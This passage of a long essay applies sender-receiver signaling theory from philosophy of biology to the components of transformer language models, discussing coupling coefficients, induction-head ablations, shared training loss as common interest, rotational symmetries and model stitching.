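In a transformer, the competence condition would rule out every internal receiver. No head or neuron acts on anything outside the network, so only the network as a whole could be a receiver. The flexibility condition excludes much less, because almost every component is flexible in the weak sense that its response to the same contribution varies with the rest of the residual stream. Suppose a simplified neuron outputs its total reading of the stream when the total is positive, and zero otherwise. If one writer contributes 1 and the others together contribute −2, the output is 0. If the others together contribute 1, the output is 2. The case against internal receivers therefore rests on competence, and on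 whether a component can earn a reward at all when the whole network shares one loss.

In *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), Cao considers whether the neuron is the wrong functional unit. If the brain's function is to process signals, its functional units should be whatever sends and receives them. Neurons are the usual candidates, with their electrical pulses as the signals, but synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit this description better. The activity of some brain cells that are not neurons might also count as signaling.

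A researcher could also count an attention head as one receiver or as three, because the head has separate weights for its queries, keys and values.

### Artiga's reply

Artiga does not require receivers to be agents; it is enough that selection gave the sender and the receiver their functions. Artiga answers Godfrey-Smith by disputing step 4, the claim that nothing favors one way of dividing the brain over another. Neuroscientists already divide the brain into working parts and test hypotheses about how these parts interact, so they have evidence besides the wiring.

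Artiga's example is face recognition. On one view, the occipital face area detects a face and passes its output to the fusiform face area, which identifies whose face it is. On a rival view, the fusiform area makes the first rough classification and the occipital area then analyzes the details. The two views reverse the sender and receiver, and evidence can count against one of them. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still classify an image as a face, which is a problem for the first view.

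Evidence can also bear on how large a receiver is. After researchers trained people to tell apart invented objects called Greebles, the brain area thought to specialize in faces no longer responded significantly more to faces than to Greebles. Defenders of a specialized face area replied that the experimenters had drawn its boundary too widely and included a neighboring region that responds to bodies.

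Artiga argues that finding many signals in the brain would count against the framework only if neuroscientists recognized far fewer representations, and that they already attribute representations to single pulses, populations of neurons and oscillations.

These examples are good evidence that boundaries inside a brain need not be arbitrary. They don't show that every web has one correct division, and Artiga accepts that a full answer would have to go case by case.

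Artiga also discusses how brains differ from the plain signaling game in that many of their parts have neither direct input from the world nor direct control over behavior. Artiga turns to a model by Skyrms in which a sender sees one of two states and signals to an intermediary, which then sends its own signal to a receiver that acts. All three earn a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state. Signaling systems can evolve in this game and are its only strict equilibria. The intermediary only receives and sends signals, but its rule still contributes to success. The sense of touch has a similar structure, since signals from the skin pass through the brainstem and the thalamus before they reach the cortex.

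Brains also contain feedback loops, and another of Skyrms's models allows signals in both directions. One player faces one of two decisions and signals which. The other player can observe either of two features of the world, looks at the one that matters for that decision, and signals back what it sees, and the first player then acts. Artiga compares this with the visual system, where cooling a higher area in macaque monkeys weakened the responses of lower areas that supply it with information.

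In both models, however, the modeler chooses the players in advance. The models show that isolated parts and parts connected in loops can form signaling systems, but they do not show how to find the players in a network that nobody has divided into parts.

Both complications are milder in a transformer. While the network processes a given text, no component reads the output of a later one, so there is no feedback. Its components are also less isolated than most neurons, because the code for the current token stays in the running sum and whatever a component adds reaches the final matrix. Wang found that heads and neurons in every layer of GPT-2 small are tuned to the token codes more closely than expected by chance, and that heads in the first layer write strongly in directions that the final matrix reads.

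### Brette's objection to the coding metaphor

Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, argues that only the experimenter literally decodes anything, although neuroscientists often say that neurons encode a stimulus and other parts of the brain decode it. A decoder turns a signal back into the original message. An experimenter can do this by estimating the angle of a line from a neuron's activity, but the brain does not turn its own activity back into angles.

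Brette adds that an encoding needs a reader that already knows how the code relates to the world. A theory of representation was supposed to explain that knowledge, so the explanation is circular. A loose definition of a code also includes too much. The firing rate of heart cells rises with running speed, but few people would say that it encodes running speed.

Sender-receiver analysis avoids part of this objection because its receivers act on signals without decoding them. They need only a rule that leads to the right act, which selection or learning can supply without any knowledge of the code. The framework can also explain what is odd about the heart example, since heart rate would be a signal of running speed only if something responded to heart rate because it tracks speed.

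Brette also objects that the coding metaphor encourages explanations such as "neuron X causes behavior B". In Brette's view, a system of coupled parts is explained by how its processes are organized, not by single parts or pairs of parts. Brette calls the picture behind the metaphor a bureaucratic model of the brain, in which agents pass encoded messages along a chain of command. A transformer fits this picture somewhat better than a brain does, because it maps an input to an output and has no activity of its own between inputs. But the warning about pairs still applies directly to sender-receiver analysis, since a pair is its basic unit.

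### Measuring who can read whom

Researchers can examine every weight in a transformer and calculate how well each component's output matches what each later component reads. This gives them evidence about the transformer's internal boundaries that they can't get from a brain.

A head's write matrix is the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Its attention also depends on a single combined matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, because the match between a query and a key equals $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$. An earlier head's output can enter a later head in three ways, each with its own read matrix:

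| What the earlier head's output affects | Read matrix of the later head |
|---|---|
| The keys, which help determine where the later head attends | $W_{QK}$ |
| The queries, which also help determine where it attends | $W_{QK}^\top$ |
| The values, which determine what it copies | $W_{OV}$ |

Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score for testing whether one head reads what another has written. Wang extends the same formula to every type of component and calls the result the coupling coefficient. For a writer with write matrix $W$ and a reader with read matrix $R$, it is

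$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons, $C$ is simply the size of the cosine of the angle between the writer's output direction and the reader's input direction.

Suppose the stream has only four dimensions and a writer adds only to the first. A reader that responds only to the first dimension has a coefficient $C$ of 1, and one that responds only to the second has $C = 0$. A reader that responds to all four equally receives everything the writer adds, yet it has $C = ½$, which is no better than chance. Randomly rotating either side in a stream of $d$ dimensions gives an average $C^2$ of exactly $1/d$, which is ¼ here. In GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, the average is about 0.0013, which corresponds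 to a $C$ of about 0.036. A high coefficient therefore means that the reader responds selectively to the writer's directions over everything else in the stream.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which gives 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer head and a later-layer head. The earlier head can connect to the later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, so there are 28,512 possible connections. Wang compared each connection with the values that random rotation would produce. For connections through the keys, 55% of pairs were more than two standard deviations above chance and 34% were more than two below. For connections through the values, the figures were 25% and 65%. In a network of the same shape with random weights, about 2% of pairs were that far above chance and about 2% were that far below.

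When a pair of heads scores far below chance, the later head reads mostly from directions that the earlier one does not write to. The weights are then a reason not to count the later head as a receiver, at least through that input, even though it is downstream.

Too many pairs of heads have high scores for the scores alone to identify the receivers. Averaged over the three inputs, 47% of the possible connections were well above chance. Wang therefore applied a stricter standard and compared each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of layers, which left 1,051 of the 28,512. That number depends on how the spread of the scores is measured. Wang used a method that extreme values hardly affect, and switching to the ordinary mean and standard deviation removes 61% of the connections. Deciding which heads are connected thus involves some of the choices that worried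 Godfrey-Smith, although here they are explicit and anyone can check how much they affect the result.

The selected connections link 717 pairs of heads, 391 of them through only one of the three inputs. This somewhat supports treating the inputs as separate receivers, much as Cao considered synapses in place of neurons.

### A head or a group of heads

Wang next used a standard algorithm to sort the heads into groups with many links inside them and few between them. It produced five groups, each spread over at least eight of the twelve layers. One group, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which Wang had identified separately, based on their behavior.

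To find out what this group does, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The first half is unpredictable, but a model can predict the second half well by copying from the first. GPT-2 small's average loss fell from 12.61 on the first half to 0.21 on the second. Wang then ablated sets of heads by replacing each head's output with its average, which removed the information it carried about the input. The table gives the share of the improvement that disappeared, along with the median for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

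| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Copying ability lost | Lost with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| All but the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The previous-token head is a natural candidate for a sender. It attends to the token before the current one and can leave a record of that token in the stream. An induction head needs such records to find where the current token occurred before. Of all the earlier heads, the previous-token head couples most strongly to the keys of each of the five induction heads. Yet ablating it alone reduced the model's copying ability by only 1.9%. Ablating the 24 other heads reduced it by 13.5%, which is within the range that Wang saw for random sets. When Wang ablated all 25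 together, it fell by 72.9%. This is probably because the previous-token head and some of the others can stand in for each other.

The sender in this case is probably several heads that can each supply what the induction heads need, so an observer who tested them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. This fits Brette's point about organization. But the group of 30 is not a single sender, because it also contains the heads that read the signal. For copying, the group is closer to a complete sender-receiver system, with each role shared among several heads.

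The algorithm's division is fairly stable but not unique. In ten runs with different random starting points, it found five groups nine times and six groups once. The five induction heads were in the same group every time, while some other heads changed groups.

Similar experiments on larger models make single heads look even less suitable as units. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% of the copying ability, while ablating their whole group of 47 heads removed 93.4%. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and ablating it removed 97.1% of the copying ability. Ablating equally large sets of heads from outside the group removed 2.9%. But if we treat over two-fifths of the heads as one unit, we learn little about which head sends what to which.

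Single neurons are also too small to be the units for copying. Ablating the 100 neurons in GPT-2 small with the strongest coupling to the induction heads removed less than 1% of the copying ability, and ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%. These experiments all concern copying, which depends mainly on heads. The right units for another task, such as recalling facts, could be quite different. A claim about senders and receivers in a transformer should therefore name the task as well as the components.

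### "Sender" and "receiver" in path patching

Researchers who trace influence inside transformers already use the words "sender" and "receiver" in a method called path patching. They run the network on two inputs, such as two sentences that differ in one name, and record the activations. They then rerun it on the first input, but give a later component (the receiver) the output that an earlier component (the sender) produced on the second input. The other routes between the two components keep their original values. If the network's answer changes, the sender influences it through the receiver.

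In path patching, the sender is where the researcher takes the replacement output from, and the receiver is where the researcher inserts it. The researcher chooses both, and the receiver can even be the network's final output. The procedure does not require a payoff or a history in which the two components adapted to each other. It would also run on a network with random weights, and would find that some components influence others there. Path patching can provide evidence about what a component does with a given input, which any sender-receiver analysis needs, but calling components senders and receivers does not show that they signal to each other.

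### Decodable information and used information

Similarly, what a researcher can read off an activation can differ from what the network does with it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties that people conflate when they call an internal state a representation. The state may carry information about something, that information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that other parts of the system could use, and other parts may actually use it.

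A state can have some of these properties without the others. The retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple decoder cannot extract it until many further stages of processing have put it into a usable format. A rat's brain might hold easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help it find the exit. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can even contain relevant information in a readable format and have no effect on anything.

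A probe tests for the first and third properties, because a successful one shows that the information is present in a format that something simple could read. In sender-receiver terms, the probe is a new receiver that the researcher has added to the network and trained with its own payoff, accuracy. Its success shows what information that receiver can get from the activation, but the network's own components may respond to the activation differently or not at all.

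The coupling coefficient helps to show how this could happen. Suppose a head writes a fact into the stream along some direction, and the read matrices of all later components turn that direction into zero. A probe could recover the fact perfectly, but every later component would have a coefficient of 0 with that direction and could not respond to it. (The network rescales the stream before each reading, so the direction would still have a slight effect on the overall scale.)

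A high coefficient does not show that a connection is used either. Wang stresses that the map shows potential connections, not the signals sent on any given input. Wang did find indirect evidence of signals between neurons. In GPT-2 small, 2,066 pairs of neurons have a coefficient of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activity of such pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. But two neurons can be active together because both respond to something else.

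To show that a component uses information, a researcher has to intervene. Baker and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Many parts of a monkey's visual system carry information about which way dots on a screen are moving, but researchers say one area represents that direction, partly because stimulating it changes the monkey's judgments. Baker and colleagues ask for the same kind of evidence from language models, where changing the internal state should change the output predictably.

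Interventions also have limits. As the previous-token head shows, a component that matters can seem unimportant if other components can perform its function. A clear effect also does not by itself show what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades which region of the frog's brain controls the strike at prey, but they still disagree about what the activity in that region represents.

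## Components that share one loss instead of having payoffs of their own

Suppose an intervention shows that a later component uses what an earlier one writes. The two may still not be sender and receiver, because in a signaling game both players also get payoffs, and the payoffs shape their rules. This leads to an objection:

1. Signaling models assign a payoff to the sender and a payoff to the receiver.
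2. An attention head or a layer gains and loses nothing, since training scores only the network's final output.
3. Therefore signaling models do not apply to heads or layers.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith give the second premise some support by comparing the parts of a person with the stages of a person's life. Someone who leaves a note for the next morning has a full set of beliefs and desires at both times, and can even want different things at each, while the spatial parts of an organism have no such set.

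The first premise is true, but it allows the two payoffs to be identical. The second is true only if a payoff has to benefit someone, which is not what the word means in evolutionary models.

### A shared loss as complete common interest

Lewis began with players who want much the same things, such as the sexton and Revere. If we take the negative of the loss as the payoff, the components of a network are even more closely aligned, because they all have the same payoff.

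Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, measure how far the interests of a sender and a receiver agree. Their measure, $C$, compares how the two players rank the receiver's possible acts in each state. It counts the pairs of acts that they rank in opposite orders, then rescales the count so that $C$ is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they disagree on every pair. One of their examples has these payoffs, with the sender's first:

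| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Act 2 | 6, 5 | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 6 | 5, 3 |

In state 1, both players prefer act 2 to act 1, but they disagree about the other two pairs. They agree on all three pairs in state 2 and on none in state 3. They therefore disagree on five of the nine pairs, so $C = 1 - 5/9$, or about 0.44. With a single loss, the two numbers in each cell are the same, so $C$ is always 1.

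Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 random games at each level of $C$ and looked for equilibria in which the receiver's acts depend on the state through the signals. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with $C$, though a few games had one even at $C = 0$. Using a model of evolving populations, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found in *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (2015) that $C$ also strongly predicts how much information the signals transfer.

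Even at $C = 1$, some games had no equilibrium of this kind. In about one in nine, the same act was best in every state, so the receiver could ignore the signals. A shared loss therefore removes one obstacle to signaling but does not guarantee it. An activation is useful as a signal only if the best response to it varies with the input.

Complete common interest also removes any reason to deceive. Shea and colleagues describe a game in which sender and receiver agree about state 3 but not about states 1 and 2. In state 1, act 3 earns the sender 10 and the receiver 8, while act 1 earns the sender 2 and the receiver 10. State 2 is similar, except that the receiver prefers act 2. The sender uses one signal for both states, so the receiver can't tell whether act 1 or act 2 would be best for it and chooses act 3 instead. If their payoffs were equal, the sender would gain nothing by hiding which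 of the two states had occurred.

If a head writes the same thing for two kinds of input, the distinction may not affect the loss, or training may not have found a way to use it. The head isn't withholding information from later components, since they all share one loss. It can still be wrong about an input, but the error doesn't serve a separate interest. Honest signaling between components therefore needs no special explanation, such as the costs that biologists often invoke to explain why animals with conflicting interests don't bluff. The network as a whole can still mislead a user, whose interests may differ from what the loss rewards.

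Martínez describes a sender and receiver with different interests as jointly managing a channel to minimize two measures of distortion, each measuring how far the result falls short for one of them. Components that share one loss have only one such measure.

Reports can still be distinguished from orders when components share one loss. Sender and receiver have equal payoffs in Huttegger's and Zollman's models, and also in the four-escapes case, where call A still counts as a report.

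### Payoffs for rules

Artiga accepts that neurons probably have no motives or desired outcomes. But in evolutionary models, a payoff measures how many future players will follow a rule, so it belongs to the rule rather than to the player who follows it. To find payoffs inside a brain, researchers should look for whatever makes some rules spread or persist and others disappear.

Artiga takes three kinds of reward for neurons from Cao's work. Each has a possible counterpart in a trained network:

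| Reward | Example in a brain | Closest counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Supporting cells feed a neuron after intense activity | None in ordinary training, though weight decay is loosely similar |
| Collective | A group of neurons does its task well, and learning preserves what they did | The gradient of the shared loss |
| Distal | The animal reproduces, and its offspring have neurons of the same type | Developers copy or build on networks that perform well |

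Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. An attention head that no longer helps reduce the loss will fade, somewhat as weaker cells are replaced by stronger ones in a growing population. But weight decay treats all weights alike and doesn't reward a head for signaling well.

The distal reward exists, but it is the same for every head in a network, whatever each contributed, because developers keep or discard whole networks. The collective reward is the closest match, because gradient descent adjusts each component's weights according to how they affect a result that all the components produce together.

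A critic might object that no single head produced that result alone. Artiga answers the same objection about neurons by pointing out that anything with a function normally depends on other parts. The gallbladder's function is to store bile, for example, even though it can do this only if the liver, the small intestine and other organs also work.

### How the receiver's rule determines the sender's credit

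The earlier network with two weights shows how this dependence works. If $w_1$ is the writer's weight and $w_2$ the reader's, the output is $y = w_2 w_1 x$. With a target $t$ and half the squared error as the loss, $L = \tfrac12 (y - t)^2$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y - t)\,w_2\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y - t)\,w_1\,x.$$

Let both the input and the target be 1. If $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$, the output is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. The gradient is −0.5 for $w_1$ and −0.25 for $w_2$, so gradient descent raises both weights.

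If only the reader changes, to $w_2 = -1$, the output is −0.5 and the error is −1.5. The gradient for $w_1$ becomes $(-1.5)(-1) = +1.5$, so gradient descent lowers $w_1$. The writer's rule and its activation, 0.5, are the same as before, but training now pushes the activation in the opposite direction. If $w_2 = 0$, the activation has no effect on the output, and the gradient for $w_1$ is zero.

Lewis's game has the same structure. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the loss is 0 when the signs match and 2 when they differ. Which value of $w_1$ is better depends on the other weight, just as the sender's rule s1 succeeds with r1 and fails with r2. This dependence between components' rules makes the situation a coordination game, so it is not a reason to reject the signaling model.

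### Training as a game

*Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) shows that training a neural network is equivalent to a game. Every unit except the inputs is a player, called a protagonist, which chooses the weights on its incoming connections. All protagonists have the same payoff.

If this payoff were the negative of the loss, a point where the gradient is zero would not always be an equilibrium. No small change would help there, but a unit might still gain by jumping to very different weights. The game therefore includes other players that replace curved functions with linear approximations. The antagonist does this for the loss, and players called zannis do it for the functions that the units apply.

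When these extra players choose their best responses, the protagonists' payoff equals the loss with its sign reversed, and it has the matching slope. If everyone else's choices stay fixed, each protagonist's payoff is a straight-line function of its own weights, so it can gain by changing them unless the slope is zero. Schuurmans and Zinkevich prove that the equilibria correspond exactly to the points where the gradient of the loss is zero. (If the weights have limits, an equilibrium can also lie at a limit, where the only improvement would be to go beyond it.)

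In the two-weight network, the gradient is zero wherever $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and the loss there is 0. The gradient is also zero when both weights are 0, but the loss there is ½. Changing either weight alone cannot reduce the loss at this point, because the writer sends the same value for every input and the reader's output does not depend on that value. This point corresponds to the weak equilibria of Lewis's game.

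Schuurmans and Zinkevich also used the game to develop a new way to train networks. Each unit learns separately by regret matching, a method in which a player shifts toward choices that would have served it better in the past. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, the resulting networks made fewer errors than networks trained by the usual methods, and many of their weights were zero. Treating units as players was useful in practice, even though every unit still learned from the gradient of the same loss.

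This shows that components can be players with payoffs while sharing one loss, but it does not make them senders and receivers. The players choose their weights simultaneously, and none of them observes a state or responds to a signal. The theorem also concerns units that apply a smooth function to a weighted sum, and an attention head is not such a unit.

Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, define a game for attention heads. They give head $i$ the private cost

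$$C_i = \pi_i\,L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the network's prediction loss, $\pi_i$ is the head's share of the credit, $\theta_i$ stands for its weights, and the last term penalizes large weights. They prove that when each head lowers its own cost, all of them descend a single common function. The proof works for any positive shares that add up to one, so the shares are assumptions and not measurements of what each head contributed.

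The heads' interests can diverge in this game because each head is penalized only for its own weights, so its payoff would be higher if another head did the computation. But training does not require assigning penalties this way. If every head were penalized for all the heads' weights, the extra terms in head $i$'s penalty would not depend on $\theta_i$, so its gradient would be the same and the network would train identically. With equal credit shares, the heads would then have complete common interest. Whether heads compete therefore depends partly on how a researcher chooses to describe them.

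Chakrabarti and Balachundar also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with extra penalties intended to reduce redundancy and correlated errors among its heads. On six tests of hallucination (false or unsupported output), it did about 8% better on average than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its scores on tests of knowledge hardly changed. This is some evidence that overlap between heads can be harmful, but it isn't evidence that the heads had conflicting interests beforehand, because the penalties only changed the loss they all shared.

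### Units with rewards of their own

Other designs give single units their own rewards. *Training spiking neural networks using reinforcement learning* (2020) traces the idea to Klopf's 1982 "hedonistic neuron", which adjusts its activity to maximize its reward. *Metabolic cost as an organizing principle for cooperative learning* (2012) models neurons whose reward functions differ because each neuron is exposed to different parts of the brain's activity. *Giving Up Control* (Ott, 2020) proposes building intelligent systems from self-interested neurons.

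*Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2020) compares a shared reward with separate ones. When every unit learns by trial and error from the same reward, the units on average follow the gradient of that reward. But they learn slowly, because their only feedback is a single number for what all of them did together.

In Chung's alternative, only the output unit gets the network's reward. A hidden unit is rewarded when the weights that later units place on its output grow in size. In signaling terms, a sender gains when its receiver relies on it more. If there is one later unit and its weight changes from $w$ to $w'$, the reward is $w(w' - w)$. A change from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.08, and so does a change from −0.8 to −0.9, because the later unit responds more strongly in both cases. A change from 0.8 to 0.7 gives −0.08.

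The interests of a unit and of the network can now differ. If a penalty limits the size of the weights, hidden units also compete for them. Chung proves that these units still approximately follow the gradient of the network's reward, but with an error that grows with the size of their outgoing weights, so the units that the network relies on most can diverge the most from its goal. In Chung's experiments, this method was much faster than training with a shared reward and slightly slower than backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients.

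*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system whose units take part in auctions, with rules designed to make each unit's best strategy coincide with the best policy for the whole system.

In all of these designs, each unit has a defined payoff that its own learning rule increases. Ordinary end-to-end training defines no such payoff for any component, so claims that heads compete or free-ride need further justification.

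### Heads that suppress what others promote

Some heads seem to work against others. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier components promote "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes other words more likely, including the correct one, "war". On ordinary text, this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

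Researchers studying narrow tasks had found that heads of this type systematically favored the wrong answer. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces the model's overall loss on ordinary text.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the earlier components give "love" a probability of 0.6 and "war" 0.2, and that suppression lowers "love" to 0.3 and raises every other word in proportion, so that "war" rises to 0.35. If the next word is "war", the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.05. If it is "love", the loss rises from 0.51 to 1.20. If the next word is always one of these two, suppression lowers the average loss when "love" is correct less than about 45% of the time.

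The heads that promote "love" and the head that suppresses it have opposite effects on that word, but the same loss measures the success of both. Their interests would be opposed only if some outcome were better for one head and worse for another, which cannot happen when they share a loss. Schuurmans and Zinkevich make a similar point about their protagonists, which have a common goal but can interfere with one another's actions.

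Removing other heads can also change what a suppressing head does. In a task of completing a sentence with the right name, McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy the name to the output. Two suppressing heads then had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the later heads' compensation for the removal.

### The payoff of an internal act

Part of the original objection remains. In Lewis's game, a table gives the payoff for each act in each state. Inside a network, an act such as adding a certain vector to the residual stream has no payoff until the rest of the network is fixed, because it affects the loss only through the components that respond to it. The same act can lower the loss with one set of later weights and raise it with another.

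A researcher can construct a payoff table by freezing all the weights, forcing a component to perform each act in turn, and recording the loss. Each act's payoff includes any compensation by later components if they respond to the change as usual, but not if the researcher holds their activations at their original values.

This weakens functional content in particular, because functional content depends on the baseline payoff for ignoring the signal. In Shea and colleagues' three-state example, lowering the baseline from 4 to 3 would change the content of signal A from "state 1" to 0.8 for state 1 and 0.2 for state 2. In a network with backup heads, the baseline can depend on whether the researcher lets those heads compensate.

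The formal version of Huttegger's test has a more basic problem, because it requires a payoff that depends on who deliberates. The prediction loss depends only on the network's output, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, whether the writer or the reader does most of the processing. A penalty on weights might favor one arrangement, but for reasons unrelated to the urgency or delay that motivated Huttegger's model.

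Comparing amounts of information doesn't require payoffs, so this problem doesn't affect it. Lewis's check for discretion and Zollman's criterion need payoffs only to show that the rules are in equilibrium. That test changes one rule while holding the others fixed, so a payoff table from the frozen network is suitable. Training gives only limited assurance that the rules are in equilibrium, because gradient descent compares each rule only with slightly different ones.

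## Codes set by gradient descent instead of evolved or learned convention

Lewis called signals conventional because players could swap them and do just as well. A convention in this sense involves equally good alternatives, mutual adjustment between the sender's rule and the receiver's, and a history that explains why the players keep their code. Evolution and trial-and-error learning can produce all three. Gradient descent works differently, so each is worth checking separately.

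### Equally good codes

The network with two weights had equally good solutions with opposite signs. A large network has many more alternatives, and the simplest come from reordering neurons. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If two neurons in a layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the layer still adds the same vector to the residual stream, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) calls the networks related in this way an equivalence set.

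The code in the residual stream can also change continuously. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, a writer adds (2, 0), and a reader weights the two dimensions by (3, 1). The reading is 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn changes the contribution to (0, 2) and the weights to (−1, 3), and the reading is still 6. If only the contribution rotates, the reading drops to 2.

In general, a rotation multiplies vectors by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, for which $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix $I$. If a researcher replaces every write matrix $W$ with $QW$ and every read matrix $R$ with $RQ^\top$, each connection stays the same:

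$$(RQ^\top)(QW) = R\,(Q^\top Q)\,W = RW.$$

The stream now contains $Qx$ instead of $x$. Adding contributions still works, because $Qx + Qy = Q(x+y)$.

The network also rescales the stream before each reading, and this step must be compatible with the rotation. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the typical size of its entries, and a rotation doesn't change that size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. *SliceGPT* (2024) solves this by moving the subtraction into the neighboring weights, so that any rotation leaves the output unchanged.

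Engineers already use this freedom. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models so that they can run on 4-bit numbers. This works because rounding causes smaller errors under some rotations than others, so the alternatives are equally good only in exact arithmetic.

One writer and one reader cannot change the residual stream's code alone. *ARO* (2026) stresses that every matrix connected to the stream must use the same rotation, including the token codes at the start and the final matrix at the end. But an attention head's queries and keys can rotate together without affecting anything outside the head. The stream's code is therefore a convention of the whole network, though a head can also have its own conventions.

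A rotation preserves all lengths and angles. If a network writes "leopard" and "hyena" in nearly the same direction, they stay close in every rotated version, and a reader that responds to one will still respond partly to the other. The coupling coefficient also stays the same. The orientation of the code as a whole is arbitrary, but the relations between its signals affect what the network computes.

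### What stitching shows

These symmetries prove that other codes would have worked. They don't show whether separate training runs produce different codes, or whether any differences go beyond a rotation. Researchers study this by stitching networks together. They run the early layers of one network, translate the activations with a small extra layer, and feed the result into the later layers of another. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives the translation layer very little capacity, so it can align two codes but can't do much of the task itself.

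*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes an early result by Csiszárik and colleagues. They took image networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and matched their activations with surprising accuracy using one affine layer, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

*Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) looked for a rotation between pairs of identical image classifiers, using 1,024 samples without information about which activations in the two networks came from the same image. In many cases, the stitched networks were still about as accurate as when the researchers used all 1,024 matched pairs, so the geometry of the two codes was similar enough for the method to find the translation. This is good evidence that much of the difference between such networks is arbitrary,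 like the choice between one lantern and two.

The match between language models is less exact. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined models of different sizes from the same family, which had the same training data. They trained affine layers to reproduce the other model's activations, and then measured the stitched model's loss on ordinary text:

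| Early layers | Later layers | Stitched loss | Loss of the model that supplied the later layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 2.77 | 11% |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 3.07 | 9.1% |
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 3.99 | 3.14 | 27% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | 4.21 | 3.60 | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 3.28 | 2.36 | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 2.73 | 2.52 | 8.3% |

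For comparison, guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. The first row is the clearest success. GPT-2 small alone has a loss of 3.07, so GPT-2 medium's later layers could use the translated activations about as well as GPT-2 small's own later layers could. In the Pythia pairs and in the step up from the smaller Gemma model, the stitched model did worse than either original.

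The translation loses little of the smaller model's information. When Chen and colleagues translated its activations into the larger model's code and back, the smaller model's loss rose by less than 1% in all three families. They conclude that the two models use their activation spaces differently, and that a linear translation can't remove this difference. They also transferred single steering directions between the two Gemma models to control the language of the answer. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

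*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compared several kinds of stitching layer on image tasks and found that a small nonlinear network generally did better than a linear layer. But this is only weak evidence that the codes differ nonlinearly, because the paper suggests that stitching may also help by combining information that each network has separately.

A stitched network can also perform well for the wrong reason. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) fed activations from a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier layer of another, and the combination was still highly accurate. They suspect that the stitching layer finds a different input that leads to similar answers, rather than reproducing the code that the later layers normally receive. This concern applies less to the language-model results, because Chen and colleagues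 trained their stitches to match the receiving model's activations. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a badly trained stitch can disrupt any network that uses it (*Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, 2025).

Networks that start from the same weights can keep much of the same code, even when further training changes how they use it. Post-training, which turns a base language model into an assistant, starts from weights that already have a code. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites earlier evidence that the base model's representations largely carry over to the post-trained version. Laubrock then stitched versions of the same model together to find where post-training had changed its judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In the two models with saved copies from each stage of post-training, the weights responsible for the change were in the early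 layers.

### Adjustment with and without a gradient

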